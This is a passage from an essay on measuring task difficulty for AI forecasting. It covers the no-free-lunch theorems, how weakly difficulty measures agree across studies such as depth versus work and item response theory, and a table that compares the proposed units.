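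A second Django repair was hard because the benchmark's prompt left out necessary information. Agents succeeded only 9% of the time, which put it among the hardest tenth of tasks, though Krsteski and Meyer's predictor had predicted about average difficulty. Adding the missing details would probably bring its difficulty closer to average without changing the repair itself. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 tasks that models often failed.

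The way a problem is presented can affect its difficulty even when no information is missing. *np hard does not mean easy* describes software that finds the best whole-number solution to a set of constraints. The software decides where to search next by comparing ratios of the constants in the problem. If the user's choice of units makes a ratio smaller than 10^−16, rounding errors make the software search in the wrong places, so the same problem can be much easier in better units.

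Some tasks need a lot of one resource and little of another. To find the parity of 500 binary digits, a solver needs to remember only "even" or "odd" but must update its answer 500 times. In another task, five footballers swap positions three times and the solver must say where one of them ends up playing. This takes only three updates, but the solver must tell 120 possible line-ups apart. Which task is harder therefore depends on whether steps or memory are scarcer.

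The difference in difficulty between computing a rule and learning it from examples can be even larger. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of AES, a standard cipher. A computer with the secret key encrypts a message almost instantly. A network with hand-set parameters could do the same, because networks can imitate logic circuits. But if the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, a learner that sees only messages and their encrypted versions cannot find the rule in a practical amount of time. AES may therefore have a modest representable size but no trainable size.

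The ranking of tasks by difficulty also depends on which cases are included. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. Judged by its worst cases, it is harder than any task an algorithm can solve. Yet Zhao reports that automated tools in a 2025 competition gave an answer for all 2,057 benchmark programs, and that language models achieved comparable accuracy. The programs people write tend to have conventional loops and predictable structure.

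Finally, which of two tasks is harder can depend on the required success rate. In an invented example using the item response formula, drafting an email has a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 0.5, because readers' tastes vary, while long division has a difficulty of 1 and a steepness of 2. If ability rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in model size, reaching 50% success requires a model ten times larger for division than for the email. Reaching 90% requires an ability of 2.1 for division and 4.4 for the email, so the email requires a model about 200 times larger than division does.

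Asking for the best answer instead of a good one has a similar effect. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) describes random problems for which no known efficient algorithm is guaranteed to come close to the best solution. One example is finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a random network. A fairly large group is easy to find, but the largest may be infeasible to find.

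### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

A theorem from the 1990s seems to rule out any general notion of difficulty. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered algorithms that look for the best option by testing options one at a time. A problem, f, gives every option a score. For any two algorithms, a1 and a2, they proved that

Σ_f P(scores | f, m, a1) = Σ_f P(scores | f, m, a2)

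where "scores" is the list of scores an algorithm has seen after testing m different options, and the sum covers every possible problem. Averaged over all problems, any two algorithms do equally well, even if one of them picks options at random.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher who opens any two boxes finds at least one coin in six of the eight. Looking into the first box before choosing the second doesn't help, because each of the other two boxes holds a coin in two of the four arrangements that remain possible.

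*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the equivalent result for learning. Every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible ways of labelling examples "yes" or "no".

These theorems show that comparing solvers, or saying how hard a problem is for them, requires some assumption about which problems and solvers count. In a 1995 paper, Macready and Wolpert asked whether some classes of problem are intrinsically harder than others. They found that no problem was harder than any other when they averaged over all algorithms, but that some classes were harder when they judged each class by the algorithm that is best for it. Whether intrinsic difficulty exists therefore depends on which of these two reasonable definitions is used.

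A difficulty scale for language models may still be possible despite these theorems, because they give equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all of those are random noise. At most one in 512 binary strings of a given length has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues point out that real data are highly compressible, and they found that neural networks also favour simple patterns. Networks designed for images did well on tables about flight delays and advertising clicks, and both GPT-3 and untrained language models favoured simpler number sequences.

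Forecasters care about a small group of solvers, mostly transformers trained on human text, and about tasks that matter to people. Within that group, these tasks could still have a fairly stable order of difficulty. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue that a learning algorithm needs a starting assumption as well as data, and that researchers can justify the algorithm relative to that assumption. A difficulty measure could likewise be sound relative to a stated family of models.

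But choosing a family of solvers does not guarantee a good measure. By 2003, researchers had proposed many measures of what makes a problem hard for genetic algorithms, which improve a set of candidate solutions through mutation and selection. Guo and Hsu wrote in *GA-Hardness Revisited* that none of these measures reliably predicted difficulty.

### How well do the measures agree?

Three recent studies suggest that different measures of task difficulty agree only weakly. If difficulty were one property, the measures should rank tasks in roughly the same order.

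Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, compared two measures of a problem's structure with the length of written reasoning at which models most often answered correctly. They measured this length separately for each model and problem type. They described each of ten tasks as a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. For parity, the states are "even" and "odd", and the machine takes one step per digit.

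Across 11 models, this best length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps (range 0.60 to 0.96) but only 0.23 with the number of states (range −0.88 to 0.84). The correlation with states was negative for one model, whose best reasoning length tended to fall as the number of states rose. Without that model, the average rises to 0.34.

The number of states stood for different things in different tasks, such as grid size or the number of logical operators. One task used the number of people to measure both steps and states, so the two could not be separated. The best reasoning length measures effort rather than failure, and Lee and colleagues found that tasks with similar accuracy could have different best lengths.

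Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict failure itself. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, based on the results of 497 AI agents. They then predicted each difficulty from information available before any agent had tried the task. For some of the features, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write reasoning about each task and measured how uncertain smaller language models were about each next token of that reasoning. Other features included the length and structure of the task's description.

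The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the fitted difficulties when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on benchmarks left out of training. In a version of the test with slightly higher correlations, the predictor identified the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Krsteski and Meyer compared tasks only within each benchmark, so their results don't show whether a hard web-browsing task is harder than a hard mathematics problem.

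They also tested whether fitted difficulty matched human working time. On the tasks with recorded times, the rank correlation was 0.42, much weaker than the one BRIDGE found on METR's tasks.

In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) distinguished the work and depth of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Work is the number of operations a task takes, and depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. Renaming a thousand files takes a lot of work but has a depth of 1 if a single script can do it. They estimated work from the length of a reference solution. They estimated depth by telling agents how many turns they had, from 1 to 80, and recording the lowest limit at which either of two models succeeded.

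On 105 tasks from two benchmarks compiled by people, other models succeeded less often on deeper tasks, even after Huang and colleagues controlled for work. The partial correlation was −0.31 overall and −0.49 on one of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, so depth accounts for about a tenth to a quarter of the variation in rank that work leaves unexplained. Once depth was known, the number of turns agents took when turns were unlimited added no information about success. Difficulty labels that language models produced while generating tasks had correlations with success of only −0.07 to −0.11, whereas ratings by the people who wrote Terminal-Bench 2.0 reached −0.46.

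Only tasks with both a lot of work and a lot of depth were harder than the rest, so a scale that added points for each would wrongly rate tasks with just one as harder. Depth also depends on the solver, since adding the second model lowered the measured depth of a quarter of the existing tasks it attempted. A task that neither model passes has no measured depth, so the measure can't be used for the tasks forecasters most want to rate.

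### Does a unit need a theory?

One argument for keeping a simple unit of difficulty is that a measure can be useful before anyone understands what it measures. People used thermometers throughout the 18th century, long before physicists had a sound theory of heat, because the readings predicted when water would freeze or wax would melt. By the same argument, human working time or an item response score only needs to predict which models will succeed.

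But mercury and alcohol thermometers gave similar readings at everyday temperatures, whereas measures of difficulty often disagree about the order of tasks. Thermometers also had a limited range. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so measuring lower temperatures required another instrument and a way to join the two scales. Forecasters always work beyond the range of their scale, because no model has yet succeeded at the tasks they want to forecast.

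For the comparison with temperature to hold, someone would have to fit a unit of difficulty using small models and easy tasks, use it to forecast the size at which larger models succeed at harder tasks, and be right repeatedly for several model families. Jones's work on Hex comes closest, but it covers one game and forecasts compute rather than model size. METR's time horizon has followed a fairly steady trend, but over calendar time.

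### Tracking several features at once

A proposal from May 2026 recommends recording several features of each task, because human working time may leave out part of what makes a task hard. These features include labour cost, calendar time, what someone would pay for the result, and how much information a person had to give the AI when they worked together. Researchers could then see which features predict success and study the tasks where those predictions fail. Price alone is a poor predictor. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the amount the client paid had little to do with how hard the job was for models.

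The proposal favours the joint cost of human and AI work as a headline measure. Timing unaided people is becoming harder because few programmers want to do long tasks without AI. Measuring joint cost lets them work as they normally would, and it allows for teams and differences in skill.

Joint cost has the drawback of changing as AI improves. If an engineer spends ten hours on a task at $150 an hour and $200 on AI, the cost is $1,700. If better AI later reduces this to four hours and $100, the same task costs $700. The proposed remedy is to keep separate sets of tasks for different dates, but a long-range forecast would still need a way to convert from one set to the next.

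Supporters would have to show that features chosen on some benchmarks predict success on others better than human time does, and that each feature's weight stays the same as models grow. Krsteski and Meyer's results are discouraging because using more language models to score the tasks improved their predictions on familiar benchmarks but not consistently on new ones.

### Ranking tasks by the feedback they give

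Zhao argues that what limits progress on a task is the information it gives a learner, not model size or the choice of algorithm. The resulting hierarchy has five levels:

| Level | Feedback | Example | Predicted effect of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that separates right from wrong | The halting problem | None |
| 1 | The target shifts in response to the learner | Gaming a ranking algorithm | Unstable |
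| 2 | Noisy | Spam detection | Depends on the amount of data |
| 3 | Errors show up eventually, but nothing confirms success | Program testing | Improves without confirmation |
| 4 | Immediate and certain | Checking a formal proof | Predictable |

A forecaster can assign the level before training any model by asking how feedback on the task works. Code generation draws on two levels, because a model learns from existing programs (level 3) and compilers and tests can also check its output (level 4). Zhao uses this to explain why models have progressed so reliably at programming.

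Some of Zhao's examples fit the hierarchy badly. The halting problem is at level 0, yet tools and language models handle it well on ordinary programs. Zhao answers that the levels describe practical difficulty on the data a learner meets, but then a task's level also depends on the range of cases. By contrast, AES seems to belong at level 4 because anyone with the key can check a predicted encryption at once, yet no practical learner can master it from examples.

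Zhao accepts that the framework would be in doubt if tasks at higher levels did not scale more predictably than tasks at lower ones, with model design and the amount of data held constant. To test this, researchers would have to assign the levels before training a family of models, then compare the forecasting errors at each level. Even if the test supported the framework, forecasters could not work out the number of parameters a task needs from its level, because level 4 includes both one-line proofs and proofs that mathematicians have sought for centuries. At most, the hierarchy could help them decide which tasks have a trend worth extrapolating.

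### The proposed units compared

The table compares each unit with the four requirements for a usable unit. A unit also counts as having equal steps if its logarithm does. No unit meets all four requirements for tasks in general. Bits come closest, but only for memorised facts. Human working time applies to the widest range of tasks.

| Unit | Measurable before any model succeeds? | Equal steps? | Same order for different models? | Compares different kinds of task? |
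|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a sum, side of a board | Yes | Yes for Hex, probably for addition | Yes, within one kind of problem | No |
| Fewest possible steps | Rarely, because nobody can prove the minimum | Doubtful, since steps did not add up as predicted | Untested | In principle |
| Number of skills | Only after someone defines a skill | In theory | Untested | In principle |
| Bits of information | Yes for invented facts, roughly for real ones | Yes for memorised facts | Mostly, under the same training conditions | Only among tasks of recall |
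| Order or dimension in a proof | Yes, if the task has an exact statement | In theory, with unknown constants | Only for the network designs in the proof | No |
| Item response difficulty | No | Roughly, against compute | Mostly, with exceptions between developers | Yes, if results overlap |
| Ratings of a question's content | Yes | Unknown, and the top level has no upper limit | Partly | Yes, on several scales |
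| Human working time | Yes, if people can finish the task | Roughly, against compute | Roughly, on software tasks | Partly, since horizons vary by type of work |
| Samples needed to tell a model from an expert | Only by estimate | In theory | Untested | No |
| Turns in sequence (depth) | No | Unknown | Partly | Only among terminal tasks |
| Joint cost of human and AI work | Yes, if people with AI can finish the task | Untested | Untested | Yes, at a given date |
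| Level of feedback | Yes | No, it is only a ranking | Untested | Yes, but coarsely |
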